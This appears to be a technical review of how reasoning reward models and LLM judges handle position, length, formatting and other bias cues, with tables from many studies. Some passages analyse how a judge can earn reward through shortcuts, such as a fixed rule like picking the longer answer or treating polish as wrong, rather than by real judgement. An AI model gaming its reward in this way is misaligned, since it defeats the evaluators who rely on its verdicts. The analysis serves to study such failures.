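The average reward is 0.25 for a coin toss and zero for a judge that always picks the same slot. But a judge can do better than a coin toss without knowing which answer is right. If it always picks the longer answer, its verdict doesn't depend on order, and its average reward is 0.5 when the longer answer is right half the time. The consistency reward therefore favours any fixed rule about the content of the answers, even a bad one.

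The remaining remedy is to score the answers separately, as the pointwise J1 does. In training, each pair becomes two prompts, and the judge earns a reward of 1 if the better answer gets the higher score, so nobody has to supply the correct scores.

Asking a judge for scores doesn't help by itself if it still reads the two answers together, as DeepSeek-GRM can. Whitehouse and colleagues trained a version of J1-8B to read both answers together and score each. It was right in both orders on 41.7% of JudgeBench pairs, compared with 42.0% for the version that only names a winner.

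Liu and colleagues rely on shuffling the answers before each of DeepSeek-GRM's samples. If the first answer in the prompt always gets an undeserved bonus of δ points, each answer receives it about half the time. The typical imbalance left in the average score difference after *k* samples is

$$\frac{\delta}{\sqrt{k}}$$

Suppose one answer gets a 1-point bonus because of its position, and the better answer deserves a lead of 0.4 points. Ignoring other randomness, a single sample gives the wrong result half the time. With 8 shuffled samples, this falls to 14%, and with 32 it falls to 1%. Putting exactly half the samples in each order would cancel the bonus. Shuffling therefore protects DeepSeek-GRM when it votes over many samples, but not when it makes a single judgement.

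### How the remedies worked in J1

Whitehouse and colleagues compared the remedies on the correctness part of PPE. The last two columns below are calculated from their figures, with a tie counted as half right.

| Judge | Right in both orders | Flips or ties | Wrong in both orders | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, pairwise, untrained | 30.2 | 44.1 | 21.4 | 54.4 |
| J1-8B, each pair in one random order | 38.3 | 36.7 | 22.4 | 58.0 |
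| J1-8B, both orders | 39.1 | 36.8 | 21.5 | 58.8 |
| J1-8B, consistency reward | 43.9 | 28.7 | 27.3 | 58.3 |
| J1-70B, both orders | 61.2 | 21.9 | 16.0 | 72.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, separate scores, untrained | 42.9 | 25.1 | 32.0 | 55.5 |
| J1-8B, separate scores | 53.8 | 9.4 | 36.8 | 58.5 |
| J1-70B, separate scores | 65.0 | 13.7 | 21.3 | 71.9 |

Some pairwise rows don't quite add up to 100, probably because a few judgements contained no readable verdict.

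After training on both orders, J1-8B changes its verdict on 36.8% of pairs when the two answers are swapped, down from 44.1% for its base model. But it changes its verdict just as often (36.7%) when each training pair appears in only one random order. This makes sense because a random order already removes any advantage from favouring one position. On JudgeBench, training on both orders did lower the rate, from 32.9% to 27.7%, a difference of only 18 pairs.

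The consistency reward has a clearer effect, cutting the flip rate to 28.7%, but average accuracy didn't improve. Compared with training on both orders, the share of pairs judged correctly both times rose by 4.8 points and the share judged wrongly both times rose by 5.8. This fits the calculation above for a judge that replaces a preference for one slot with some other fixed rule.

A low flip rate does not mean a judge is accurate. EvalPlanner-8B, the earlier judge trained on the same pairs with DPO, flips on 25.7% of pairs, fewer than any pairwise version of J1-8B, but its average accuracy is 52.7%, lower than the untrained Llama model's.

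The JudgeBench scores hint at the direction of the bias. The untrained 8B model scored 67.4% with the pairs in one order and 42.3% in the other. A gap that wide is very unlikely unless the model prefers one position and the right answer is in one position more often than the other. The gap was 11.7 points in the same direction after training on both orders, and 12.3 points in the opposite direction with the consistency reward. If every model saw the pairs in the same two orders, the judge trained with the consistency reward is about as biased as the one trained on both orders, but towards the other position.

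The J1 models with the main reported scores were trained on both orders of each answer pair, with the ordinary reward for correct verdicts. Whitehouse and colleagues report results with the consistency reward only for the 8B model. J1-70B still changes its verdict on 21.9% of the PPE pairs when the two answers are swapped.

### What separate scores cost

Asking the untrained 8B model to score the answers separately raises its position-consistent accuracy from 30.2% to 42.9%, which is above the 39.1% that pairwise J1-8B reaches after training on both orders. Separate scoring has an advantage on this metric, because random guessing gets up to 50% with it and only 25% with a pairwise judge, so the comparison does not show that changing the prompt helps more than reinforcement learning. The trained pairwise judge has the higher average accuracy, at 58.8% against 55.5% for the untrained model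 with separate scores.

The trained J1 judge at 8B has an average accuracy of 58.5% when scoring each answer separately and 58.8% when judging them as a pair. At 70B, the figures are 71.9% and 72.6%. Scoring separately removes the effect of order but does not improve accuracy.

Pairwise verdicts and separate scores show the judge's uncertainty in different ways. If a user runs pairwise J1-8B in both orders and keeps only the verdicts that agree, it decides about 61% of the pairs and gets about 65% of those right. When it scores each answer separately, J1-8B decides 91% of the pairs and gets 59% of those right. The user can see that a verdict is unreliable when it flips, but not when a wrong answer scores 7.2 against 7.0. The user could require a minimum gap between the scores, but would have to choose how large.

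Scoring each answer separately can produce ties. The judge never sees the other answer, so nothing prompts it to distinguish between two answers of similar quality, and its scores differ less than those of a judge that sees both. J1-70B gives both answers the same score on 13.7% of the PPE pairs. A training algorithm can't learn from a tie which answer to prefer, and a user who wants the best of several answers may find two or three tied for the top score.

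Averaging repeated scores breaks most ties. With 32 samples per answer, J1-70B's accuracy with separate scores rises from 65.0% to 74.8% on the correctness part of PPE. Breaking the ties at random would have given 71.9%, so the averaged scores contain information about which answer is better. The gain is larger on the human-preference part, from 50.6% to 65.1%. Pairwise J1-70B, with voting over 32 samples, scores 73.7% on correctness and 67.0% on human preference, but separate scoring needs 64 judgements per pair, 32 for each answer.

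Scoring answers separately also removes only the effect of their order relative to each other, and order within an answer can matter too. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models on multiple-choice questions, moving the correct option between positions A and D. All the models showed statistically significant position bias, with deviations of 2% to 28% across the positions. The score from a judge that reads one answer at a time could still depend on whether a list in that answer starts or ends with its strongest item.

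### JudgeLRM's swap test

Chen, Hu and colleagues ran a swap test on the validation split of JudgeLM, the dataset that supplied JudgeLRM's training pairs. JudgeLRM-7B gave the same verdict in both orders on 84.5% of pairs, compared with 77.1% for the untrained Qwen model and 85.8% for GPT-4.

The remaining verdicts, which changed with the order, show which position each judge favours. Qwen favoured the first answer on 13.0% of pairs and the second on 9.9%, a gap of 3.04 points. JudgeLRM favoured the first on 5.4% and the second on 10.1%, a gap of 4.72 points. The bias towards the first answer fell by more than half after training, but the bias towards the second didn't fall, so the net preference switched to the second answer and became slightly larger. Chen, Hu and colleagues describe JudgeLRM as more balanced because of the fall in bias towards the first answer. Of the verdicts that changed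 with the order, 57% favoured the first answer before training and 65% favoured the second afterwards.

The preference is small in both models, so the improvement in consistency matters more than the shift in direction. On Norman and colleagues' scale for position bias, which equals half the gap between the two leans, JudgeLRM would score 0.024 and Qwen 0.015. The general-purpose judges in their study ranged from 0.002 to 0.192.

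The cause of the improvement is less clear. Chen, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned the same Qwen model on the same data by imitation, but didn't run the swap test on that version. JudgeLRM may have become more consistent because of reinforcement learning, or because it was trained on 100,000 similar comparisons. The test also can't show whether the improvement carries over to other kinds of questions and answers.

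### Swap tests by the developers of a rival

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, tested three 7B reasoning judges that other groups had trained: RRM-7B, which is a Reward Reasoning Model, and two RM-R1 models. The paper promotes its own judge, Rubric-ARM, a pair of Qwen3-8B models trained alternately by reinforcement learning, one to write a rubric for the prompt and the other to apply it.

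Each judge evaluated the pairs in their original order, then with the two answers in every pair swapped. The table gives accuracy in each order. In the last four tests, which are about following instructions, an answer typically loses because it breaks a stated requirement, such as a word limit.

| Test | RRM-7B | RM-R1-Qwen-7B | RM-R1-DeepSeek-Distilled-7B | Rubric-ARM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench, chat | 73.9 / 82.1 | 82.1 / 82.4 | 87.1 / 82.7 | 89.9 / 88.4 |
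| RewardBench, hard chat | 61.6 / 72.1 | 63.4 / 71.1 | 67.3 / 69.5 | 79.4 / 80.3 |
| FollowBench | 53.8 / 64.7 | 57.1 / 56.3 | 79.0 / 70.6 | 84.9 / 85.7 |
| PPE-IFEval | 29.6 / 75.8 | 54.8 / 50.4 | 52.8 / 54.7 | 71.8 / 71.0 |
| InfoBench | 62.3 / 74.2 | 81.8 / 69.9 | 78.3 / 68.4 | 86.1 / 87.9 |
| IFBench | 30.2 / 74.2 | 53.8 / 54.1 | 53.2 / 60.6 | 65.3 / 66.9 |

RRM-7B's verdicts depend heavily on the order of the answers. On PPE-IFEval, its accuracy is 75.8% in one order and 29.6% in the other, and the gap on IFBench is almost as wide. Its average over the two orders is close to 50% on both tests, so it barely distinguishes better answers from worse ones and chooses by position instead. On the four tests where its average is higher, the gap is 8 to 12 points. This fits the survey's observation that order matters most when the choice is hard.

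The two RM-R1 models are much steadier. Swapping has its largest effect on InfoBench, where accuracy falls from 81.8% to 69.9% for the Qwen version and from 78.3% to 68.4% for the DeepSeek version. For the Qwen version, the gap is below one point on three of the six tests. One of those is IFBench, where its accuracy is also near 50%, so a model can judge poorly without strongly favoring one position. A strong preference would have produced a large gap on IFBench, because RRM-7B's 44-point gap there shows that the right answers are mostly in one position.

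Some of the smaller gaps are probably noise. Xu and colleagues also ran each judge with the answers in each pair randomly ordered, which should give a score about halfway between those from the two fixed orders. RM-R1-Qwen-7B scored 71.3% on InfoBench in random order, when halfway would be 75.9%. On PPE-IFEval, it scored 55.2% in random order, higher than in either fixed order. Xu and colleagues measure variation as the range across all three runs, so this noise adds to the average ranges they report, which are 22.1 points for RRM-7B, 4.6 and 6.2 for the RM-R1 models, and 1.3 for Rubric-ARM. I would not read much into RM-R1 gaps below about five points.

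 The gaps on InfoBench are large enough to take seriously.

A small gap doesn't prove that the verdicts are stable, either. If accuracy is $a_1$ in one order and $a_2$ in the other, and the judge always names a winner, its flip rate *F* can lie anywhere in the range

$$|a_1 - a_2| \le F \le \min(a_1 + a_2,\ 200 - a_1 - a_2)$$

with every figure in per cent. RRM-7B must therefore change its verdict on at least 46% of the PPE-IFEval pairs. For RM-R1-Qwen-7B on IFBench, the range runs from 0.3% to 92%, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. The table shows how strongly each judge prefers a slot, but says little about how many individual verdicts would survive a swap.

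Xu and colleagues credit Rubric-ARM's stability partly to shuffling the answers during training. They don't test a version trained without shuffling, so the swap results can't confirm this. Rubric-RM, an earlier judge that also writes rubrics, was trained only by imitation, yet its average variation is just 2.5 points. The rubrics may matter more than the reinforcement learning, since a checklist of requirements gives the judge a basis for its verdict other than the answers' positions.

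### How much ordinary reinforcement learning helps

Two papers from Baidu compare a model before and after ordinary GRPO training on labelled pairs, and count a pair as correct only if the judge is right in both orders. In the ConsistRM paper, Liang and colleagues found that GRPO raised Qwen3-4B's average over RewardBench and JudgeBench by only 1.4 points, from 59.9% to 61.3%. ConsistRM, their method, which uses no human labels, raised it by 5.3 points.

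On RewardBench, Qwen3-4B judged 78.6% of pairs correctly in a single order and 69.7% correctly in both orders. If the single-order score is typical of both orders, the model changed its verdict on about 18% of pairs when the answers were swapped. The same calculation gives about 17% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 12% after ConsistRM. Ordinary reinforcement learning, which rewards correct verdicts, made the judge slightly more accurate but barely more consistent.

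Qin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ReflectRM*, found a less uniform pattern over five benchmarks.

| Training | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.3 | 59.8 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 59.7 | 61.0 |
| With practice at comparing analyses | 61.7 | 62.5 |
| The same, with sampling and voting (ReflectRM) | 64.5 | 63.7 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning added 5.4 points at 4B but only 1.2 at 8B, where the JudgeBench score fell from 52.7% to 48.9%. Most of the 4B gain reflects steadier verdicts, because the model's ordinary accuracy over four of the benchmarks rose by just 0.8 points. Rewarding correct verdicts can therefore help with order, though the gain may depend on how unstable the model was to begin with. On the human-preference part of PPE, for example, the untrained 4B model was right in both orders on only 34.9% of pairs, and training raised this to 46.6%.

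ReflectRM adds a second task to the training. The model reads two analyses of the same pair, one that led to the right verdict and one to the wrong verdict, and learns to pick the better analysis. When judging, it writes eight analyses and compares the one it is most confident in with each of the other seven. The analyses that win then vote on the verdict. This takes 15 judgements for each order of the answers, so the full gain of 10.2 points at 4B isn't a fair measure of the training. With a single judgement, the extra task adds 2.0 points to ordinary reinforcement learning at 4B and 1.5 at 8B.

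The ConsistRM and ReflectRM papers shouldn't count as independent confirmation of each other, because ConsistRM's eight authors all worked on ReflectRM too, and both papers use ordinary reinforcement learning as the baseline their own method has to beat. The set-up also affects scores. Untrained Qwen3-4B is right in both orders on 69.7% of RewardBench pairs in one paper and on 74.8% of a sample of 1,000 in the other. That difference is larger than the one ordinary reinforcement learning made in either paper.

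### Tests of general-purpose judges

Several recent studies measure order effects without promoting a new judge. They test general-purpose models rather than J1, JudgeLRM or RM-R1, but they include some models that developers use as a starting point for training such judges.

*PRIMEAPE* (2026), a benchmark for judges in several languages, found the strongest preference for the first answer in Qwen2.5-7B, followed by Llama-3.1-8B. JudgeLRM-7B and one of the 7B RM-R1 models start from the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-7B, and J1-8B starts from the instruction-tuned version of Llama-3.1-8B. The most biased judge in Norman and colleagues' study was Qwen 3 8B. Its score of 0.192 means that it changed its verdict on at least 38% of pairs when the answers were swapped, if it always named a winner. Rubric-ARM and the larger ConsistRM and ReflectRM models are built on it. Developers of small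 reasoning judges therefore start with models that are unusually sensitive to order and have plenty of room for improvement.

Larger or newer models aren't reliably free of position bias. Norman and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 would all have a position bias below 0.05. With built-in reasoning switched off in all three, only Gemini did, at 0.038. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested judges on pairs of written summaries, showing each pair in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked whichever summary came second both times on 794 pairs, and whichever came first both times on one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had a much more even split, favouring the second position on 68 pairs and the first on 38.

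Whether a judge favours the first or second answer can also depend on the test. GPT-4o-mini favoured the second summary in *BayesJudge*, by 273 pairs to 27. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), it favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. A swap test on one dataset is therefore a poor guide to how the same judge will behave on another. This is a particular problem for JudgeLRM, because its developers tested it on the dataset they had trained it on.

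An even split between the first and second slots can also hide the effect of order on verdicts. GPT-4.1-mini favoured the first answer on 17 of the 29 questions, which is well within chance, but order had a statistically significant effect on the verdicts of both GPT models on 24 of the questions. Across the judges in *PRIMEAPE*, the preference for the first slot was fairly modest. They picked whichever answer came first in both orders on 15.0% of comparisons and whichever came second on 4.2%, but they kept their verdict in only 64.8%.

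### What random order hides, and what judging twice costs

Showing each pair once, in a random order, gives a fair estimate of accuracy but hides a preference for one position, because the gains and losses cancel out. Xu and colleagues' main comparison lists RRM-7B at 51.0% on PPE-IFEval. That score suggests the judge can't do the task, but it doesn't show that swapping every pair would move its accuracy by 46 points. Similarly, the three pairwise versions of J1-8B score 58.3%, 59.2% and 58.4% on PPE in a single order, although one of them changes its verdict after a swap far less often than the others.

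Showing the two answers in random order treats both chatbots fairly when people want to know which one wins more often over thousands of prompts. It doesn't help people who need to know which of two particular answers is better, because the judge sees that pair in only one order and may well have given the opposite verdict in the other.

Judging each pair in both orders reveals verdicts that change with the order, but it doubles the work. In timings that Xu and colleagues took from an earlier paper, RM-R1-Qwen-7B takes 260 seconds to judge 100 prompts in one order, and JudgeLRM-7B takes 26. Comparing every pair among eight answers in both orders takes 56 judgements, whereas scoring each answer separately takes eight. J1's judgements are also shorter when it scores answers separately, at 300 to 400 tokens compared with about 500 for a pair.

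A user who already samples several judgements and takes a vote can test both orders without extra computation by running half of the judgements in each. For other users, the second order is worth running only if they do something with the disagreements other than settle them by coin toss, which would bring accuracy back to the single-order average.

Xu and colleagues use two other methods when they train a language model with Rubric-ARM's judgments. When building preference pairs, they discard any pair on which the two orders disagree. With a judge like J1-8B, that would mean losing more than a third of the data, and the remaining pairs would be the easier ones. In online reinforcement learning, they compare each new answer with a reference answer in both orders and average the results. The new answer earns 1 if it wins twice, 0.5 if it wins once and 0 if it loses twice. This keeps every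 pair and gives the language model no reward for a preference that depends only on order, but a judge whose verdict often changes with the order would give many answers the same reward of 0.5.

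## Tests that add length, polish and distracting cues

Tests for other biases work much like the swap test. Researchers take a pair of answers, knowing which is better, add one irrelevant feature, and see whether the verdict changes.

No published test of this kind appears to cover RM-R1, J1, JudgeLRM or DeepSeek-GRM. The nearest substitute is a judge that Zhou and colleagues trained from JudgeLRM-7B's base model with similar reinforcement learning.

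### How JudgeBiasBench adds a cue

Zhou and colleagues built JudgeBiasBench from HelpSteer3-Preference, a large collection of answer pairs labelled by people. They sampled 500 pairs for each of twelve biases. For the seven biases that concern style, Gemini-2.0-Flash rewrote the answers so that the worse one had a feature that might tempt a judge. The table shows five of these features in answers to the question of whether 0.9 or 0.11 is larger.

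| Cue | What changes in the example | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|
| Length | The wrong answer mentions a detailed examination of the decimals | 291 |
| Formatting | The wrong answer gets a bold heading and a bold conclusion | 304 |
| Authority | The wrong answer cites an invented reference work | 380 |
| Majority opinion | The prompt states that 90% of people think the wrong answer is better | 500 |
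| Superficial reflection | A line between the answers reads "wait, wait, wait...let me think about it" | 500 |

The last cue imitates a change of mind, so the wrong answer, which comes second, looks like a correction of the first. Wang, Lou and colleagues used this cue in their study of general reasoning models, where they also tested distracting sentences. The other seven biases involve confident wording, agreement with the user, emotional tone, spurious detail, gender, race and position.

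Rewriting can accidentally change which answer is better. When a model reformatted a weak reply to "I want to argue with you" for Zhou and colleagues' training data, the result was a useful guide to debating that was better than the preferred reply. To avoid this problem in the benchmark, the researchers had Gemini-2.5-Pro judge every rewritten pair again and kept only the pairs where its choice still matched the human label.

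This filter also removes pairs with sound rewrites. In the race test, the only change is a short phrase about identity, yet 203 of the 500 pairs failed the check. That phrase hardly alters an answer's quality, so Gemini's judgments probably differed from many of the original labels. The filter also removes pairs where the cue led Gemini to the wrong choice, so the benchmark may understate the effect of the strongest cues.

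Two PhD students checked 100 of the rewritten pairs. The intended feature was present in 95% of them, and the same answer was still better in 97%. Formatting was the weakest category, where the better answer changed in 2 of 16 pairs.

Questions with known answers reduce such doubts. *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026) adds invented citations to wrong answers from TruthfulQA, a set of factual questions. Its formatting test puts wrong solutions to mathematics problems in LaTeX with step headings and leaves the correct ones in plain text.

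### How much of the rate is guessing

The bias sensitivity rate counts only verdicts that were right before the cue, but some of those were lucky guesses. Suppose a judge knows the better answer in half of the pairs and tosses a fresh coin on the rest. It gets 75 of 100 pairs right, 25 of them by luck. If it judges the pairs again, about 12.5 of those 25 will come out wrong, which gives a rate of 12.5 out of 75, or 17%, with no bias at all. For a judge with original accuracy *a*, this kind of guessing produces a rate of

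$$\frac{1-a}{2a}$$

The small generative judges in Zhou and colleagues' training comparison get 70% to 76% of the original pairs right, so guessing alone could turn 16% to 21% of their correct judgments wrong. A scalar model doesn't guess at random, but a rewrite can still change its choice when the two scores are close. The drop in accuracy after the cue is added is a useful second measure because random changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancel out.

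### Results by cue

Zhou and colleagues tested 11 generative judges and 7 scalar models. The table gives the bias sensitivity rate for 10 of them, and a lower rate is better.

| Judge | Kind | Length | Formatting | Authority | Majority | Reflection | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | General, can reason at length | 11.2 | 22.1 | 3.1 | 19.5 | 11.9 | 10.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | General, reasoning | 22.5 | 17.6 | 10.6 | 15.1 | 11.4 | 11.8 |
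| o4-mini | General, reasoning | 30.5 | 13.7 | 5.6 | 8.8 | 8.5 | 12.3 |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | General, no long reasoning | 13.0 | 12.2 | 5.8 | 22.6 | 8.7 | 12.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | General, small | 41.2 | 22.4 | 12.9 | 21.7 | 7.1 | 22.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | General, small | 36.2 | 42.2 | 20.9 | 31.0 | 33.7 | 26.9 |
| Selene-1-Mini-8B | Fine-tuned judge | 23.9 | 47.9 | 21.6 | 18.6 | 15.6 | 23.9 |
| Prometheus-7B | Fine-tuned judge | 51.2 | 53.2 | 62.5 | 25.2 | 15.2 | 42.4 |
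| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Scalar | 12.5 | 22.2 | 3.5 | – | – | 11.4 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 | Scalar | 22.2 | 46.8 | 6.6 | – | – | 20.6 |

DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini learned to reason through reinforcement learning as general models, not as judges. None of the specialised judges in the benchmark learned to reason through reinforcement learning. The table also omits the base models of DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini, so it cannot show what their training changed.

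Zhou and colleagues conclude that strong reasoning makes judges less biased, citing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini. Kimi-K2-Instruct is evidence against this, because it does not reason at length before answering, yet its overall rate is almost the same as o4-mini's. Padding also misleads it far less often than it misleads DeepSeek-R1 or o4-mini, and its overall rate would be even lower without the position test, on which it does worst. Reasoning may help against false claims about majority opinion, where Kimi-K2's rate is 22.6% and o4-mini's is 8.8%, but Claude's is 19.5%. All four are large or commercially developed models with extensive knowledge, which may matter more than whether they reason first.

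The reflection test always puts the correct answer first, so a judge that favours the first answer will tend to stay with it whatever the inserted line suggests. Qwen3-8B has the lowest reflection rate in the table, 7.1%, but in the position test it abandoned 45.8% of its correct verdicts when the better answer moved from first to second. Its low reflection rate may therefore be the result of a bias towards the first answer.

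Formatting remains a weakness even for judges that do well on other tests. The newer Skywork model changes 3.5% of its correct verdicts when the wrong answer cites an authority and 22.2% when the wrong answer looks neater. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* cites earlier work in which fake references and rich formatting swayed human judges as well as language models. A reward model trained on human preferences can therefore learn the same biases.

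The overall rates for scalar models cover only nine biases because they exclude the majority, reflection and position tests. A simple average over those nine is 11.9% for Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, 12.3% for DeepSeek-R1, 9.0% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 21.7% for Qwen3-8B, the general model with the same base as the Skywork model. An 8B scalar model trained on enough good data can therefore match a much larger reasoning model on these tests.

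In *Reward Auditor*, Zang, Wei and colleagues (2025) found a similar difference between the two Qwen3-8B models. They measured how much each of 26 reward models' confidence in the better answer fell after a change to the prompt or the answers, and divided the average loss by its standard deviation to get an effect size. On RM-Bench's chat questions, longer answers produced a significant loss of confidence in Qwen3-8B (0.21) but not in the Skywork model (−0.20). This study does not cover trained reasoning judges either, because its three generative models are general models prompted to judge.

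### What ordinary reinforcement learning changes

Zhou and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to develop a method for reducing bias, and trained the same model in the ordinary way for comparison. They first trained the comparison judge to imitate a small number of judgements written by GPT-4o, then trained it with GRPO. The reward was 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, minus 0.5 for bad formatting. They also trained scalar versions from the same base model and preference data.

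| Version of Qwen2.5-7B | Accuracy before cue | Accuracy with cue | Change | Bias sensitivity rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative, untrained | 71.7 | 61.4 | −10.3 | 26.9 |
| Generative, ordinary reinforcement learning | 73.1 | 64.9 | −8.2 | 20.7 |
| Generative, bias-aware reinforcement learning | 72.1 | 77.4 | +5.3 | 10.8 |
| Scalar, ordinary training | 74.3 | 58.4 | −15.9 | 30.4 |
| Scalar, bias-aware training | 75.5 | 80.5 | +5.0 | 12.2 |

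Ordinary reinforcement learning reduced the loss only slightly, from 10.3 points to 8.2. The bias sensitivity rate fell further, but 20.7% is not much above the 18% that a judge of this accuracy could produce by guessing.

The comparison with the scalar version is more favourable to reasoning. Both models start from the same base, learn from the same source of preferences and have almost the same accuracy on the original pairs. When Zhou and colleagues add the cues, the scalar model loses nearly twice as much accuracy as the generative judge. This is close to the matched comparison that the RM-Bench results lacked, although the generative judge also learned from GPT-4o's written reasoning and was given three tests that the scalar model was not. Those tests are unlikely to have made the generative judge look better, since the untrained Qwen model does worse on each of them than it does overall.

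Reasoning therefore seems to help when the training data is the same, but it is not the only way to get the benefit. Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, which was trained on far more data, has a rate of 11.4%, about half that of the judge trained with ordinary reinforcement learning.

### Training on examples of the bias

Bias-aware training adds examples built to mislead the judge. For style cues, GPT-4o writes a new wrong answer that contains a subtle error and makes the cue prominent, then checks that the preferred answer is still better. Before GRPO, the judge imitates reasoning from 100 examples of each bias. In the main version, Zhou and colleagues use one biased pair for every four ordinary ones.

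The training cut the bias sensitivity rate from 20.7% to 10.8%. These rates pool all twelve biases, so a large improvement on one could hide little or no improvement on another. No separate result shows how much the training helped with length or authority.

The judge's accuracy rises from 72.1% to 77.4% when the cues appear, which suggests that it didn't just learn to ignore them. If it had, its accuracy should have stayed the same. Of every 100 pairs, adding the cue turns about 8 correct verdicts wrong and about 13 wrong verdicts right, so it corrects nearly half of the judge's original mistakes. In the training examples, the tempting style always belongs to a wrong answer, so a judge can earn reward by treating polish as a sign of a wrong answer. Doing the same would help it on JudgeBiasBench. The rewriting may also have made some wrong answers easier to spot, but the same rewrites lowered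 the accuracy of the other Qwen judges. The decisive test would add each style cue to the better answer, which JudgeBiasBench doesn't do.

The training also lowered accuracy compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, by 0.7 points on RewardBench, 3.7 on JudgeBench, 0.9 on RMB and 2.5 on RM-Bench. The JudgeBench change is small enough to be noise. The RM-Bench loss could come from the pairs in which the correct answer is the polished one, though the paper doesn't give separate easy and hard scores.

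Adding more biased examples, so that biased and ordinary pairs were equal in number, lowered accuracy to 75.2% on RewardBench and 53.2% on RMB. The bias sensitivity rate was 11.9%, no better than before.

### Whether the gain reaches other biases

Zhou and colleagues trained on the same kinds of bias they tested, so their results can't show whether the judge would resist a new one. In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on false and true claims about majority opinion, then tested it with other cues. Their model chooses between two options in exam questions instead of judging written answers, so the results apply only indirectly to reward models.

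Their method avoids teaching the model that a cue means "wrong". The majority claim supports the right option in half of the training questions and the wrong option in the other half. A correct answer earns 1. When the claim is false, the model gets a bonus for answering correctly and a penalty for following the claim. When the claim is true, it gets no bonus for agreeing and a penalty for answering wrongly. The aim is for the answer *Y* to depend on the question *X* but not on the cue *B*:

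$$P(Y \mid X, B) = P(Y \mid X)$$

A model that meets this condition is equally accurate whether the cue points to the right option or the wrong one. The next table shows both accuracies on 246 validation questions and the gap between them. For position, the two figures are the accuracy when the right option comes first and when it comes second.

| Cue | Before training | Gap | After training | Gap |
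|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority opinion (used in training) | 71.3 / 63.3 | 8.0 | 78.3 / 68.7 | 9.6 |
| Authority | 69.5 / 60.5 | 9.0 | 89.4 / 74.0 | 15.4 |
| Distraction | 78.8 / 45.9 | 32.9 | 81.7 / 73.9 | 7.8 |
| Position | 92.3 / 41.0 | 51.3 | 87.8 / 63.0 | 24.8 |

The training greatly reduced the effects of distraction and position, although it targeted neither. It did target majority opinion but did not reduce that gap, and the gap for authority grew. With only 246 questions, a change of a few points could be due to chance. The model also became better at answering the questions, as its accuracy without any cue rose from 66.2% to 80.8%. That improvement alone would raise its accuracy when a cue misleads.

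Wang, Zhao and colleagues emphasise larger gains, reporting that accuracy with misleading cues rose from 70.1% to 83.3% and robustness to distraction rose by 39.1%. The validation results support their claim that some resistance transfers to new cues, but do not show that the model stopped responding to the cues.

They also told the untrained model to ignore biases. Its accuracy without a distracting cue then fell from 66.2% to 40.9%, worse than guessing between two options. JudgeLRM's prompt includes a similar instruction, and there is no reason to assume it works.

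A judge's resistance to length and formatting cues is weak evidence that it will ignore irrelevant text. The scalar model Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B was trained on data designed to counter superficial preferences, and in Zang and colleagues' study neither longer answers nor Markdown reduced its confidence in the better answer. But adding a random web link to the prompt produced an effect size of 0.53, the largest among the 26 models. The same change significantly affected 12 of the 21 scalar models.

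### When a judge penalises length

JudgeBiasBench lengthens only worse answers, so a judge biased against long answers can do well on it. *One Bias After Another* instead lengthens the correct answer, in a test of five scalar reward models. For each school mathematics problem, the test compares a wrong answer with a correct one of similar length, then with a much longer version of that correct answer. The wrong answers average 184 words, the short correct answers 171, and the long correct answers 477. A model without length bias should prefer the correct answer equally often in both comparisons.

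All five models failed this test, but they did not all favor the same length. An older model based on DeBERTa could not distinguish correct answers from wrong ones in the first comparison, but often chose the correct answer when it was longer. Several newer models, including some from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, sometimes chose a short wrong answer over a long correct one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the usual preference for long answers and seem to have overcorrected.

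The Skywork models' good results on JudgeBiasBench's length test may come partly from better judgement and partly from a bias against padding that would cause errors when the longer answer is right. RM-R1 could have the same problem, because its training includes thousands of pairs designed to counter length bias. But it scores higher on RM-Bench's easy pairs than on the hard ones, which suggests that overall it still favours the more elaborate answer.

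For scalar models, *One Bias After Another* offers a repair that needs no retraining. It takes the model's internal activations for long and short versions of correct answers and finds the average difference between them, a direction *p* of length 1. It then removes that direction from the activations *h* for each new answer before the model computes the score:

$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p^\top h)\,p$$

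The repair narrowed the gap in both kinds of model without lowering accuracy on the short answers, and it also reduced a bias against expressions of doubt. Before the repair, opening a correct answer with an admission of uncertainty lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. The repair relies on a single score computed from the activations, so it doesn't apply directly to a judge that writes out its reasoning.

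### What is known about the named judges

Tests of general reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 can't replace the missing tests of RM-R1, J1, JudgeLRM and DeepSeek-GRM, because the general models are trained differently and their own results conflict. On JudgeBiasBench, imitated second thoughts misled DeepSeek-R1 and o4-mini fairly rarely. *Towards Evaluting Fake Reasoning Bias in Language Models* (2025) found less favourable results for reasoning models when it tested the cue "let me think" on multiple-choice history questions. The cue left at least 95% of verdicts unchanged in GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which do not reason at length, but only 62% in o1-mini and 71% in a 14B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Some of that instability may be random, since a 70B distilled model changed about a quarter of its verdicts while its accuracy rose slightly.

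A better substitute would be to test one model with and without reasoning, as *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) does for padding, majority opinion and distraction. That would still show the effect of reasoning in general rather than of training a judge to reason by rewarding correct verdicts.

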